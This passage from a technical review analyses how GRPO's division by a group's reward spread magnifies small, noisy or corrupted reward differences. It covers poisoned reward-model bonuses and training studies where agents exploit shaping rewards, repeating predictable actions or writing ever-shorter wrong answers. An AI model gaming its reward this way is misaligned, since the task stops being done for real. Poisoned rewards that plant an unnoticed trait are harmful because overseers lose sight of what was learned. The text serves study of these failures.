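It matters where ε goes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, adds it to the variance before taking the square root. An ε of one millionth then starts to matter when σ is near 0.001, the square root of ε, instead of 0.000001. The lone carrier in a tied group of eight gets:

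| Bonus δ | ε added to σ | ε added to σ² | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 0.00875 |
| 0.001 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 0.000875 |
| 0.0001 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.0000875 |
| 0.00001 | 2.03 | 0.01 | 0.00000875 |

With the constant in its usual place, a bonus of 0.00001 points still gets an advantage of 2.03, so at this size the constant gives almost no protection against small corrupted differences.

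Computing σ with $G-1$ instead of $G$ makes little difference, and the size of the bonus still cancels. The change raises σ by a factor of $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$. *SPPO* (2026) gives this factor for right-or-wrong rewards. In a group of eight, the only response with the bonus then has an advantage of 2.47 instead of 2.65, and the gap between its advantage and the others' is 2.83 instead of 3.02.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the $G-1$ version to examine a deliberate distortion of a tied group. Adding artificial responses with a score of zero to a group of only right answers would create a training signal. By the paper's formula, adding one zero to eight right answers gives each right answer an advantage of 0.33 and the artificial one −2.67. More zeros would raise the right answers' advantage further, but the paper reports that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

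### Groups of two

With two responses, the magnification is complete. Each score differs from the mean by half the difference between them, and σ is also half that difference, so

$$A_1 = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)/2}{|r_1 - r_2|/2} = \operatorname{sign}(r_1 - r_2), \qquad A_2 = -A_1$$

In a group of two responses, scores of 0.71 and 0.70 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do scores of 1 and 0 or 10 and 0. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that GRPO then learns only from which response scored higher, like methods that train directly on pairwise preferences. Gao and colleagues also observe that only the sign of the score difference matters.

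This can magnify or limit the effect of corrupted rewards. When clean rewards are equal, a bonus of 0.01 decides every comparison between a response that receives it and one that doesn't, and it counts as much as a larger bonus would. But it has no effect on comparisons in which the clean rewards differ by more than 0.01. A huge corrupted score also can't do more than win its comparison.

Random noise reduces the bonus's average effect. Suppose two equally good responses, one of them a carrier, each get independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The carrier then scores higher about 52.8% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.056 instead of 1. The individual updates are still full size, but nearly half point the wrong way.

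### What GRPO optimizes after the division

Bay and Yearick identify the division by σ as the step that changes the objective, since subtracting a baseline does not. The change is easy to see in a tied group. If the groups are large, the average update for one prompt is the gradient of the expected reward divided by σ. The expected reward is $c + \delta q$, where $q$ is now the probability that the model produces the feature, so the update is

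$$\frac{\delta\,\nabla q}{\delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{q}\right)$$

Mean-only normalization follows $\delta\,\nabla q$ instead. Both rules make the feature more common, but δ sets the speed only under mean-only normalization.

A KL penalty should keep the model close to the reference policy when there is little reward to gain. But Vojnovic and Yun show that in large groups, dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ is equivalent to leaving the reward unchanged and multiplying the penalty's coefficient β by σ. The division therefore nearly removes the penalty for prompts whose rewards barely differ.

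Their formulas also give the probabilities at which training would settle. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and a corrupted reward favors one by 0.01. The reference model gives the favored answer 10% of the time. With a β of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO settles when the model gives that answer 99.9% of the time with large groups, or 96% with groups of two. Neither figure depends on the size of the reward difference. Without the division but with the same penalty, the model would settle at about 13%, because a gain of 0.01 is too small to outweigh the penalty for moving far from the reference model.

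This idealized result ignores clipping and assumes noise-free scores and a model that can learn any probabilities for the two answers. The contrast also depends on the KL penalty. Without that penalty, which Hugging Face's trainer omits by default, both rules would push the favored answer's probability toward 100%. Mean-only normalization would take much longer, perhaps longer than the training run lasts.

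If corruption raises one answer's reward by less than the other answer's true advantage, the formulas still lead to the better answer. Corruption can do severe harm, but only when the two answers are almost equally good.

### Noise in groups that barely differ

Real scores rarely tie exactly, and division magnifies the noise in them just as it magnifies a bonus. If a group's clean rewards are equal, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the advantages have a typical size of 1 whether the noise is large or small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives this as its reason for dropping the division when rewards are noisy and tightly clustered.

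Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put a number on the problem. Let $V$ be the variance of a prompt's observed rewards and $\tau^2$ the part of it that comes from noise. Let $g$ be the true average update for the prompt, $\hat g$ the estimate from $G$ responses, and $s$ the gradient of a response's log-probability. If GRPO divides by the true standard deviation $\sqrt{V}$, the expected squared error is at least

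$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2$$

This floor rises as the variance of the rewards, $V$, falls. $V$ includes the noise, so the fraction $\tau^2/V$ can't exceed 1, which limits the floor. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, $\tau^2$ is 0.0025. For a prompt that the model gets right half the time, $V$ is 0.2525 and the fraction is about 0.01. For a prompt with tied clean rewards, the fraction is 1, so the floor is 101 times as high. Mean-only normalization would have the same floor for both prompts.

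For a single prompt, dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ scales the useful part of the update and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Wang and colleagues' separate limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, $\sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{V}/\tau$, holds with or without the division. The division does harm when updates from several prompts are added together, because an update that consists entirely of noise gets about as much weight as one from a prompt with real successes and failures.

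Wang and colleagues also measured gradients while training agents on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles. They sorted prompts by reward variance into six equal groups. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, but their figure shows substantial gradients even where the variance was close to zero. Elsewhere they describe the gradients in the lowest groups as nearly vanishing, so it is unclear how large those gradients were. The noise in these experiments came from sampling and from chance events in the tasks, not from deliberate poisoning of the rewards.

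Noise partly offsets the magnification of a small selective bonus. With noise of 0.05, a bonus of 0.01 in an otherwise tied group creates an average advantage gap of about 0.2 between the responses that get the bonus and the rest, instead of 3.02 without noise. That is still ten times the gap in the mixed group of four right and four wrong answers. The noise also raises the rewards of different responses each time, so over thousands of groups it mostly averages out, while the effect of the bonus adds up because it always rewards the same feature.

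### One huge score

At the other extreme, suppose that a corrupted reward model gives one response an enormous score. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, add an amount $\Delta$ to the score of response $j$ and follow what happens. The group mean rises by $d = \Delta/G$, and the variance becomes

$$\sigma'^2 = \sigma^2 + 2d\,(r_j - \bar r) + (G-1)\,d^2$$

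For a very large positive $\Delta$ the last term dominates, so σ′ is close to $\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The outlier is about $\Delta(G-1)/G$ above the mean, and the others are about $\Delta/G$ below it. Dividing gives

$$A_j \to \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_i \to -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}} \quad (i \ne j)$$

In a group of $G$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the reward, because the advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to at most $G$. If one response has advantage $A$, the other $G-1$ advantages must add up to $-A$, so their squares add up to at least $A^2/(G-1)$. Therefore $A^2 + A^2/(G-1) \le G$, which simplifies to $A^2 \le G-1$.

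In a group of eight the cap is 2.65, the same value the response with 0.71 got when the others had 0.70. The values match because the formula $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ holds whenever the bonus accounts for nearly all the differences in the group, either because the clean rewards tie or because the bonus is much larger than they are. A bonus of 0.01 reaches the cap in a tied group, whereas a bonus of 10 in a mixed group falls slightly short of it.

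The cap keeps the outlier from dominating the whole batch, but the outlier still shrinks the differences in advantage among the other responses in its group. For any two of them, the difference is $(r_i - r_k)/\sigma'$, which goes to zero as σ′ grows. Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong, and the reward model gives one wrong answer a score of 10. The scores are 10, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, with a mean of 1.75 and a σ of 3.15. The outlier gets an advantage of 2.62, the right answers get −0.24 and the other wrong answers get −0.56.

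Before the corruption, right answers had an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, so the contrast between them has fallen from 2 to 0.32. Worse, training now lowers the probability of the right answers. Here is the same group with different scores for the corrupted answer:

| Score of the corrupted answer | Its advantage | Right answers | Other wrong answers | Contrast, right vs. wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
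| 0 (clean) | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 0.00 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.40 | 0.03 |

A score of 4 is enough to stop any reinforcement of the right answers. Raising the outlier's score from 10 to 100 adds almost nothing to its advantage but removes most of the remaining contrast between the other answers. This problem occurs with reward models whose scores have no fixed limits, but not with a verifier that returns 0 or 1, because the highest score it can give a wrong answer is 1.

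A huge negative score does the reverse. If one of four right answers gets −9, the advantages are −2.62 for that answer, 0.56 for the other three right ones and 0.24 for the four wrong ones. All four wrong answers become more likely, only because one right answer scored far worse.

### Does leaving out the division help with outliers?

Mean-only normalization gives the corrupted answer in the first example an advantage of 8.25, the right answers −0.75 and the other wrong answers −1.75. The right answers are still 1 above the other wrong answers, as they were before the corruption. But the corrupted answer's advantage is 16.5 times the 0.5 that a right answer gets in a clean group of this kind. Under standard GRPO, the same ratio is only 2.62.

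In this group, every mean-only advantage is 3.15 times the standard one, so both rules push the model toward the corrupted answer and away from all the others. They differ in how much the group counts in the batch. Standard GRPO limits the harm to other prompts but loses most of the useful signal from this one. Mean-only normalization keeps that signal at its usual size, but adds an error that has no upper limit and can outweigh the signal from many other prompts.

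Batch-level scaling falls somewhere in between. If the corrupted group is in a batch with 63 clean groups that each have four right and four wrong answers, and σ_batch is computed after subtracting the group means, the outlier's advantage is 13.0 and the contrast within its group is 1.58. The clean groups' advantages also shrink, from ±1 to ±0.79. The outlier's advantage is still capped, but the cap rises with the number of scores in the calculation. It is about 21.2 for 512 scores, compared with 2.65 for a group of eight.

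### Outliers in saved reward-model scores

Li and colleagues tested their analysis on real scores from a reward model called InternLM2. They took 5,000 groups of 16 scored responses from a 4-billion-parameter model and shifted one score at a time up or down. They did no further training, so they tested the effect on the advantages, not on what a model would learn from them.

The scores had an overall standard deviation of 1.165, but the typical σ within a group was only about 0.165, so a shift that is moderate on the overall scale is very large within a group. When the researchers shifted a score by 4 overall standard deviations, σ rose to 6.9 times its original value, and 14.5% of the contrast among the other responses remained. With a shift of 16, σ rose to 27.4 times its original value, and 3.6% of the contrast remained. Putting the typical σ into the variance formula gives nearly the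 same increases. By the same formula, a shift of one overall standard deviation would double σ and halve the contrast, at least for a response that started near the group's mean.

In half of the groups, σ was about 0.165 or more, so dividing by it would turn a bonus of 0.01 into a gap of at most about 0.06. The gap would reach 3.02 only if the scores were much closer together than they usually were for this reward model on mathematics problems.

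Li and colleagues prove that replacing the group mean with something an outlier can't move, such as the median, is not enough. As long as all responses share one divisor, either the divisor stays moderate and the outlier's advantage grows without limit, or the divisor grows with the outlier and the contrast among the other responses vanishes. In the example with a score of 10, the median is 1. Subtracting it and dividing by the spread around it gives advantages of 2.78 for the outlier, 0 for the right answers and −0.31 for the other wrong ones. Training no longer discourages the right answers, but the contrast between them and the other wrong answers is as small as before.

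In the saved scores, the largest shift likewise moved a robust center by only 0.06 overall standard deviations, compared with 1.00 for the mean, but just 3.5% of the contrast survived. Preserving more of the contrast requires limiting the outlier's deviation before computing the spread, as Li and colleagues' full method does.

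## What happens in training when all the clean rewards in a group are tied?

The formulas for tied groups describe a single update. In a training run, each update changes the model and therefore the groups it produces next, so a magnified difference might average out or compound. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training the same models with and without the division by σ. In both, a small extra reward ruined the model when the division was on and did little harm when it was off. The extra reward was a badly chosen shaping term written openly into the reward code, and neither study involved an attacker.

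### A penalty for long answers

Yu used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved about 71.5% of the test problems before training. The reward was

$$r = \text{outcome} - \lambda \cdot \min\left(\frac{\text{length}}{512},\, 1\right)$$

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the length is in characters. Yu modeled the penalty on a real incident, in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7 under a hand-tuned reward.

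In the main runs λ was 0.3, so every right answer scored at least 0.7 and no wrong answer, however short, scored above 0. But when all the answers to a problem are wrong, their scores differ only by length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then produces Yu's "phantom advantages", and the shortest wrong answer gets the highest one. The update teaches the model to write shorter wrong answers about as strongly as a mixed group would teach it to solve the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) makes the general point that a length term added to the task reward keeps its influence even when the task reward barely differs between responses.

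GRPO software can drop groups that offer nothing to learn from. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this with groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The verl library lets the user choose which number the filter compares. A filter on outcomes drops a group of five wrong answers, but a filter on shaped scores, which include the length penalty, usually keeps that group because the answers differ in length. Yu trained the model without a filter, with a filter on shaped scores, and with a filter on outcomes. Each run had 40 updates, with 32 problems per update and five answers per problem. The table gives the share of 1,319 test problems that the model solved after training.

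| Groups left out of the update | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Those with equal shaped scores | 3.3% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Those with equal outcomes | 76.4% | 75.4% | 73.6% |

The middle column averages four runs, and the other two columns are single runs. Three of the four runs used the same random seed and differed only through chance effects in the software. Without a filter, the four runs at λ = 0.3 ended at 24.7%, 0%, 2.2% and 1.4%, so all collapsed, but not equally far. In the collapsed runs at this weight, final responses were about 3 to 18 tokens long. At λ = 0.5 without a filter, final responses averaged one token.

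Filtering on shaped scores did not protect the model from collapse. While the model still worked, that filter dropped only about 2 of 32 groups, compared with 16 to 24 for the filter on outcomes. When Yu checked at the point of collapse, all 32 groups consisted of identical wrong answers. The filter then caught them all, but the model had already stopped working.

The runs collapsed at every weight, as one would expect if λ cancels in tied groups. Yu also found that they collapsed faster with a larger λ, which the cancellation doesn't predict. That difference could come from mixed groups, where λ still matters, or from chance, since there was only one run per weight.

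In these experiments, Yu set the advantages of the dropped groups to zero, whereas DAPO's own trainer deletes such groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. Yu repeated the comparison with that trainer, changing only the number that the filter compares. When the filter compared shaped scores, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% and the average answer shrank from 266 tokens to 14. When it compared outcomes, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3% and answers grew from 271 tokens to 310. The trainer had to sample extra problems in 29 of the 40 updates when filtering on outcomes and in none when filtering on shaped scores. The software gave no warning that the shaped-score filter was keeping groups in which every answer had failed. DAPO's published settings use outcomes, so the danger arises when a developer adds a shaping term and switches the filter to the combined score.

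The collapse also occurred on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and with a larger model. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both fell to 0% within 20 to 30 updates unless the filter compared outcomes. With that filter, they gained 10.2 and 12.3 percentage points, reaching 52.4% and 64.7%. Each of these results, like those from DAPO's trainer, comes from one run.

### An agent rewarded for predicting what it will see

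*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* studied agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An attempt lasts up to 50 steps and earns 10 points for success and nothing for failure. Since successes are rare early on, developers often add smaller rewards along the way. Here the agent had to predict at each step what it would observe next: its location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of containers. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in that score,

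$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$. The total can't exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success, so this reward looks even safer than the length penalty.

That bound gives no protection, because the software treats each step as a separate sample with its own reward. By step $t$ the previous score $\Phi_{t-1}$ is already fixed, so it acts as a baseline, and the agent gets full credit for $\Phi_t$. $\Phi_t$ is then subtracted from the next step's reward. The agent therefore earns a reward at every step for actions whose results it can predict.

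Treating steps as samples also explains how advantages could reach 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt failed. In a pool of 200 steps, a few unusual ones can lie many standard deviations from the mean. For example, if 196 steps have a reward of 0, two have 0.05 and two have −0.05, the standard deviation is 0.0071 and the four unusual steps get advantages of 7.07 or −7.07.

The success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose to 34.4% by update 25, began to fall around update 45 and reached zero at update 85. The 8-billion-parameter model reached zero at update 65 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model at update 30. By the end, all three predicted perfectly but used all 50 steps per attempt and never succeeded. In a replay of 12 attempts, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size, and 93% of its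 actions repeated the previous one. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so error rates alone would have made it look like the better agent.

The decline reinforced itself because, as the agent succeeded less often, more groups consisted entirely of failures, and in those groups the success reward contributed nothing to the update. In a run with groups of eight, the share of all-failure groups rose from 50–60% to 100%. Larger groups didn't prevent the decline. With the total number of attempts held constant, success reached zero at update 135 with groups of eight and at update 80 with groups of sixteen.

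### Taking out the division

Mean-only normalization requires changing one setting in the code that both studies used. In Yu's experiments with λ = 0.3, it rescued every run that had collapsed under standard GRPO:

| Groups left out of the update | GSM8K, 1.5B: GRPO | GSM8K, 1.5B: mean-only | MATH, 7B: GRPO | MATH, 7B: mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0.0% | 67.5% |
| Those with equal shaped scores | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
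| Those with equal outcomes | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

Without the division, advantages are roughly six times as large in a mixed group as in a group of wrong answers, so the groups with real successes contributed most of the update. The penalty still had some effect, since GSM8K answers ended at 151 to 202 tokens, compared with roughly 270 at the start of the runs with DAPO's trainer.

Mean-only normalization also makes advantages smaller overall, but slow learning is unlikely to explain why the model didn't collapse within 40 updates. Without a filter, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 51.2% to 67.5% on MATH in those updates. However, 40 updates is a short run, and every mean-only figure comes from a single run, so the answers could have been getting worse too slowly to notice.

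The ALFWorld experiments ran for 150 updates and included mean-only training without the extra reward, a control that Yu's experiments lacked. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate in a final test of 140 games.

| Prediction reward | Division by σ | Groups of failures only | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 0.7% |
| No | No | Kept | 57.9% |
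| Yes | No | Kept | 52.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 40.7% |

Adding the prediction reward lowered the test score by 42 percentage points with the division and by 5 points without it. The 5-point drop is within the uncertainty of a 140-game test. A second run with both the reward and the division also ended at 0%.

Making the reward smaller did not prevent collapse. The three runs with weights from 0.01 to 0.1 ended training with success rates of 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%. Dropping the groups in which every sample failed prevented collapse, although it removed between 23% and 77% of the samples from each update. This resembles the effect of Yu's filter on outcomes and supports the view that the damage came from groups in which the task reward was tied.

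Results from other training algorithms fit the same explanation. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses, also divides by the group's σ, and in Yu's test it collapsed to 3.0% without a filter. GiGPO, which also compares individual steps but still divides by a group's σ, collapsed in ALFWorld. Three methods that don't divide by a group's σ did not collapse under the same prediction reward. PPO ended training with a success rate of 37.5%, a method with a leave-one-out baseline with 40.6%, and REINFORCE++, which scales by the spread of the whole batch, with 48.4%. These are also single runs, so the difference between the methods that collapsed and those that didn't is more reliable than the ranking of these three.

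*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* also tested agents in WebShop, a simulated online store where an attempt earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the request. With a small catalog, the success rate in a 200-task test was 60.0% without the prediction reward, 0.5% with it, and 57.5% with it under mean-only normalization. With a catalog of 1.18 million products, the prediction reward lowered the success rate from 28.5% to 0.5%. Failed attempts in WebShop rarely tie exactly because they can earn partial scores. The paper's explanation is that differences in the prediction reward can outweigh small differences in the task reward, but the researcher did not log how much each reward contributed to the spread.

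These comparisons are good evidence that the division helped cause the collapse, but it was not sufficient by itself. The ALFWorld agents without the prediction reward had the same division, many groups of failures early in training, and the same small penalty for invalid actions, yet they kept learning.

Removing the division that caused the failure did not reverse it. The researcher switched an agent that had been failing for 70 updates to mean-only normalization. Its advantages shrank from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but it still failed every game in all 11 checks over the next 50 updates. When every attempt fails, the success reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, with or without the division.

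### Ties among right answers

Yu attributes the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong, but the outcome filter also drops groups in which every answer is right. At 71.5% accuracy, no more than about 9 of 32 groups can be entirely wrong on average. The filter dropped 16 to 24, so many of those groups must have contained only right answers. In these groups too, normalization magnified differences in the length penalty, which favored the shortest solution. The experiment can't separate the harm done by the two kinds of group.

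The same gap affects a test that Yu began with the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model already solved 91.3% of the problems, and at most one group in 32 was entirely wrong, so Yu expected little pressure to collapse. But this measured only how often all-wrong groups occurred, and a model that strong also produces many groups that are tied because every answer is right.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) studied such ties in *CONCUR*, training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. In mathematics, a right answer earned up to one extra point for staying near a reference length, and a wrong answer earned no length reward. Their starting method, GDPO, divides each kind of reward by its own spread within the group before adding them up. If all eight answers in a group are right and one has a length reward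 0.01 below the rest, that answer's total is −2.47. If four answers are right with full length reward and four are wrong, each wrong answer's total is only −1.87. The right answer in the first group is therefore penalized more for a trivial difference in length than the wrong answers in the second group are for being wrong.

The harm was much milder than in Yu's runs. The smallest model's average mathematics score still rose from 32.2 to 41.3, but it ended 7.9 points higher without the length reward and the other secondary rewards. Most of the loss seems to come from differences among right answers, because a version of the method that erased those differences scored at least 6.6 points higher in mathematics than one that kept them. But that version also erased them in groups that mixed right and wrong answers, and near the end of the smallest model's training only 16% of the mathematics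 groups were entirely right.

Removing the division did not solve this problem. Plain GRPO without it still scored more than six points below the run without secondary rewards, probably because the length reward is so large. It is worth a full point, so a long right answer can lose as much as a wrong one even before any magnification. Mean-only normalization avoids magnifying small differences, but it can't shrink large ones.

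A group can also be tied when no one knows whether its answers are right. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyzes a method that trains without answer keys by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. If all the responses agree, the main reward gives no signal. Normalization then almost cancels the weight on any secondary reward added to it, so the secondary reward produces nearly full-sized advantages even if the shared answer is wrong.

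In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on length rewards for 1,200 updates, far longer than Yu did, with 16 answers per problem. The model initially solved 88.8% of MATH-500 problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. Training on correctness and format alone left accuracy at 88.8% after 1,000 updates. A length penalty of up to 0.3, applied to right and wrong answers alike, cut accuracy to 68.0% and the average response to 561 tokens. All three runs that combined a brevity bonus for right answers with a separate length term for wrong ones collapsed, including one that gave the wrong-answer term a weight of only 0.01 and ended at 65.8% accuracy.

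Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length term applied to wrong answers, but their evidence is mixed. Their printed formula for those three runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, while their argument assumes the opposite. When they removed that term and kept the brevity bonus, one run ended at 84.4% and the other at 59.6%. Ties among right answers may explain the second run, since the bonus still gives short solutions a higher reward than long ones. The paper's claim that advantages grow without limit as lengths become similar can't be correct, because no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87. Its other explanation, that the length term in mixed groups is small but pushes in the same direction in every update, is more plausible. The researchers never trained without dividing by the standard deviation, so we can't tell from their results how much of the collapse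 came from magnification and how much from this steady pressure.

### How long the differences last

Dividing by σ can only magnify reward differences that already exist within a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* bases its main rule, the variance-trajectory criterion, on this fact. Under this criterion, an extra signal is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups while that variation dominates the advantages. The signal's size and average value hardly matter.

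The paper compared several signals in ALFWorld, all under standard GRPO. The comparable run with no extra signal ended training with a 49.5% success rate.

| Extra signal | Differences within groups | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction accuracy | Lasted until the collapse | 1.0% |
| The agent's stated confidence | Vanished almost at once | 49.5% |
| Increases in prediction accuracy only | Lasted | 28.1% |
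| Accuracy on recall questions | Lasted | 44.3% |
| Random noise | Lasted | 23.4% |

The criterion works best for stated confidence. The agent quickly learned to report full confidence every time, which left no differences in reward to magnify. In the final test of 140 games, this agent scored 38.6%, somewhat below the 44.1% average of three agents with no extra signal, but the difference is within the uncertainty. For the reward for increases in accuracy, the researcher at first considered only the variance that would remain once the agent had mastered the prediction task. That variance would be zero, so the researcher registered a forecast that the reward was safe. But accuracy leveled off at 92% and kept fluctuating, so the agent kept earning the reward and performed badly throughout. The criterion now covers the whole course of training, partly because this forecast failed.

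The criterion gives a false alarm on the recall questions. Accuracy on them rose slowly from 65% to 95%, so the differences lasted, but the agent scored 44.3% in the final test, about the same as agents with no extra signal. The criterion also has no threshold for when a signal "dominates." It is a reasonable warning sign, but it can't predict how much harm a given signal will do.

For comparison, the researcher replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount from step to step, so normalization had as much to magnify but the agent had nothing to exploit. Success fell 26 points below the run without an extra signal, but the agent never got stuck at zero success in 150 updates, whereas it did with the prediction reward. Magnified noise does damage by drowning out useful updates, but the full collapse also required a signal that the agent could raise through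 its own behavior. Such a signal wasn't always enough, since agents could also influence the rewards for accuracy increases and for recall, and neither of those runs collapsed completely.

By this criterion, a selective bonus for a single word should stop affecting training once every response contains the word. A reward for shorter answers can keep affecting it, because answers can continue to shrink until almost nothing is left. Lee and colleagues report that penalties with a fixed length threshold stayed stable, which fits this account, since the scores tie once all the answers fall on the same side of the threshold.

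Magnified differences can persist without making training fail, or they can contribute to a failure that other settings can prevent. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 3-billion-parameter recommendation model trained on fractional rewards diverged after about 850 updates, while the 2-billion-parameter model with length control did not. The runs differed in both model and length control, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

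### What the shortcut does to the task

Yu also tried two shaping terms that did not cause collapse. The first reversed the length penalty, so the longest wrong answer scored best. Accuracy ended at 73.6% without a filter, 74.6% with the filter on shaped scores and 75.4% with the filter on outcomes. The second scored a wrong answer 0 if it marked its final number in the expected format and −λ if it didn't. With the same three setups, accuracy ended at 74.5%, 73.6% and 76.9%.

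Yu's explanation is that a model can still reason while padding its wrong answers or marking their final number properly. But a model that learns to write short wrong answers soon has no room to work through a problem, and its right answers disappear as well. The ALFWorld agent's shortcut was destructive in the same way, because an agent that repeats one predictable action can't explore the house or finish a task.

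The explanation is plausible, but the two probes don't establish it. Each probe had one run per filter, lasting 40 updates, and the reward differences that normalization would magnify may have faded early. If most answers already had the right format, most groups would have tied completely. If the reversed reward kept the 512-character limit, wrong answers longer than that would also have tied. A stronger test would use a harmless shortcut whose reward differences are shown to last, and compare results with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

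The length penalty and the prediction reward caused failures that any routine test would catch. If a poisoned reward model gave a bonus for a harmless word, the effect would probably be more like that of Yu's format reward. The trained model could use the word in every answer and keep solving problems, so a stable test score would not show that training had gone as intended.

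## Does normalization make the errors of learned reward models worse?

In the collapses described so far, the harmful score differences came from shaping terms that a developer had added. A learned reward model can cause similar trouble without any shaping term, because its own errors can supply most of the score differences within a group. Dividing by σ then turns those errors into full-sized advantages. The clearest test is on a chat model, which did better on nearly every measure when researchers left out the division. Researchers have also blamed the division for visibly spoiled pictures from image models, but their experiments don't separate it from other causes.

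### Why scores within a group are so close

All the responses in a group come from one model answering one prompt, so they tend to be similar, and training makes them more so. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* measured this with NoveltyBench, which counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.28 different answers before training and 2.08 after standard GRPO. The outputs of image models can start out even more alike. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) generated all eight pictures for a prompt from the same initial random noise.

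Reward models also have no reason to put large gaps between similar responses. Many of them follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.01 means that 50.25% of people would prefer A. But in a group of two, GRPO gives A an advantage of 1 and B an advantage of −1, just as it would if everyone preferred A. In the InternLM2 scores that Li and colleagues saved, the typical σ within a group was 0.165, about a seventh of the spread across all scores. A difference of that size would mean a preference of only 54%.

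### When noise makes up most of the spread

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* models each score as true quality plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise has variance $\tau^2$. (In the notation used so far, $f$ is the clean reward $c$ and $\varepsilon$ is the noise $u$.) The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly

$$\sigma^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

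After the division, every group's advantages have a variance of 1, and noise accounts for a fraction $\tau^2/(\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2)$ of that variance. The table gives this fraction for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Standard deviation of true quality | σ of the scores | Noise as a share of the variance | Typical noise in an advantage, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
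| 1.00 | 1.005 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.316 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.141 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.104 | 92% | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The harm again comes from adding up the updates from many prompts. Without the division, a group in the last row would contribute about a tenth as much as a group in the first row, but the division makes them count equally.

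The paper concludes that dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Its analysis assumes the noise has no preferred direction, so the conclusion doesn't cover a reward model that consistently overrates some feature.

### Training a chat model with and without the division

The same researchers tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled eight responses per prompt and scored them with a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They also tried two rewards that multiplied this quality score by a measure of diversity. One measure counted word sequences found in no other response in the group, and the other used a classifier to judge how many of the other responses differed in meaning. The paper's own method, Darling, uses the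 second reward without the division.

| Reward | AlpacaEval: with → without division | Arena-Hard creative writing: with → without | Different answers: with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.74 → 52.57 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
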